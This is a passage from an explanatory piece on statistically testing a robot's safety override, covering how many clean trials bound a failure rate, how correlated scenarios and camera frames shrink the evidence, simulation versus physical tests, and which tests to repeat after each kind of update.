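If one trial fails, engineers need about 4,750 trials in total to show the same maximum failure rate of 1 in 1,000. They should decide before testing whether to allow this extension. A team that plans 3,000 trials and extends the test after a single failure has a 7.6% chance of passing an override whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, instead of the intended 5%.

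The rule also works for false stops, with hours in place of trials. If ten robots work around the clock for 12.5 days, or 3,000 hours in total, without a false stop, the rate is probably below one per 1,000 hours. A test with some false stops can still limit the estimate. Ten in 5,000 hours would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per 295 hours.

### When the trials resemble one another

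The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. RoboGuard's 35 plans on the real robot tested seven behaviours, each in five wordings. If all five wordings of a behaviour succeed or fail together, the test contains only seven independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 35%.

Partial overlap does similar damage. If engineers run m variations of each scenario, and the results within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, then n trials are worth only about

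n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 100 scenarios with 30 variations each. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are worth about 194, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. Writing new scenarios is slower than changing the colour of the walls, but it provides far more evidence.

Camera images taken moments apart have the same problem. Ravichandran and colleagues note in their work on CORE that a hazard that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next. If a robot takes 100 pictures of a wet-floor sign as it passes, they count as one trial.

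Simulation makes thousands of varied trials practical, and Sinha and colleagues argue that much of the testing has to be done there because real-world safety testing is itself unsafe, slow and expensive. They want researchers to combine large numbers of imperfect simulated tests with a few physical ones in a statistically sound way. The small number of physical tests still limits what engineers can conclude. Suppose engineers run 200 scenarios both in simulation and on the robot, and the results always agree. The two could still disagree in 1.5% of cases, which is 15 times the failure rate the engineers hope to rule out.

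### What to repeat after an update

A run of clean trials applies only to the version engineers tested. If the override fails on trial 2,000 and they repair it, they must restart the count, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. A company that updates everything monthly would need 200 hours of physical takeovers every month to keep claiming a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

Separating the parts reduces this burden, because most changes then require only some of the tests:

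| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The robot's AI | Verdict tests on its new behaviour, long runs, and a sample of takeovers |
| The norms or the norms test | All verdict tests and the long runs |
| The fallback controller | Takeovers in every phase, and stops with loads and people |
| A sensor or its software | Verdict tests, injected faults and takeovers |
| The radio or network | Injected link faults |
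| The gripper, the load or the workplace | Takeovers and stops with loads, and the exit plan itself |

The sample of takeovers in the first row is needed because a new AI may put the robot into positions that the old one never used. If the new AI has learned to walk faster or lean further forward, the fallback controller may have to recover from states that nobody tested.

The override's hardware also ages between updates, so it needs regular inspections even when no software has changed. An AI that learns while it works has no release date to prompt new tests. Sinha and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation, as is standard for driverless cars. For a robot with an ethical core, engineers could run the verdict tests every week on a fresh copy of its AI and bring the robot in for physical tests when the results change.
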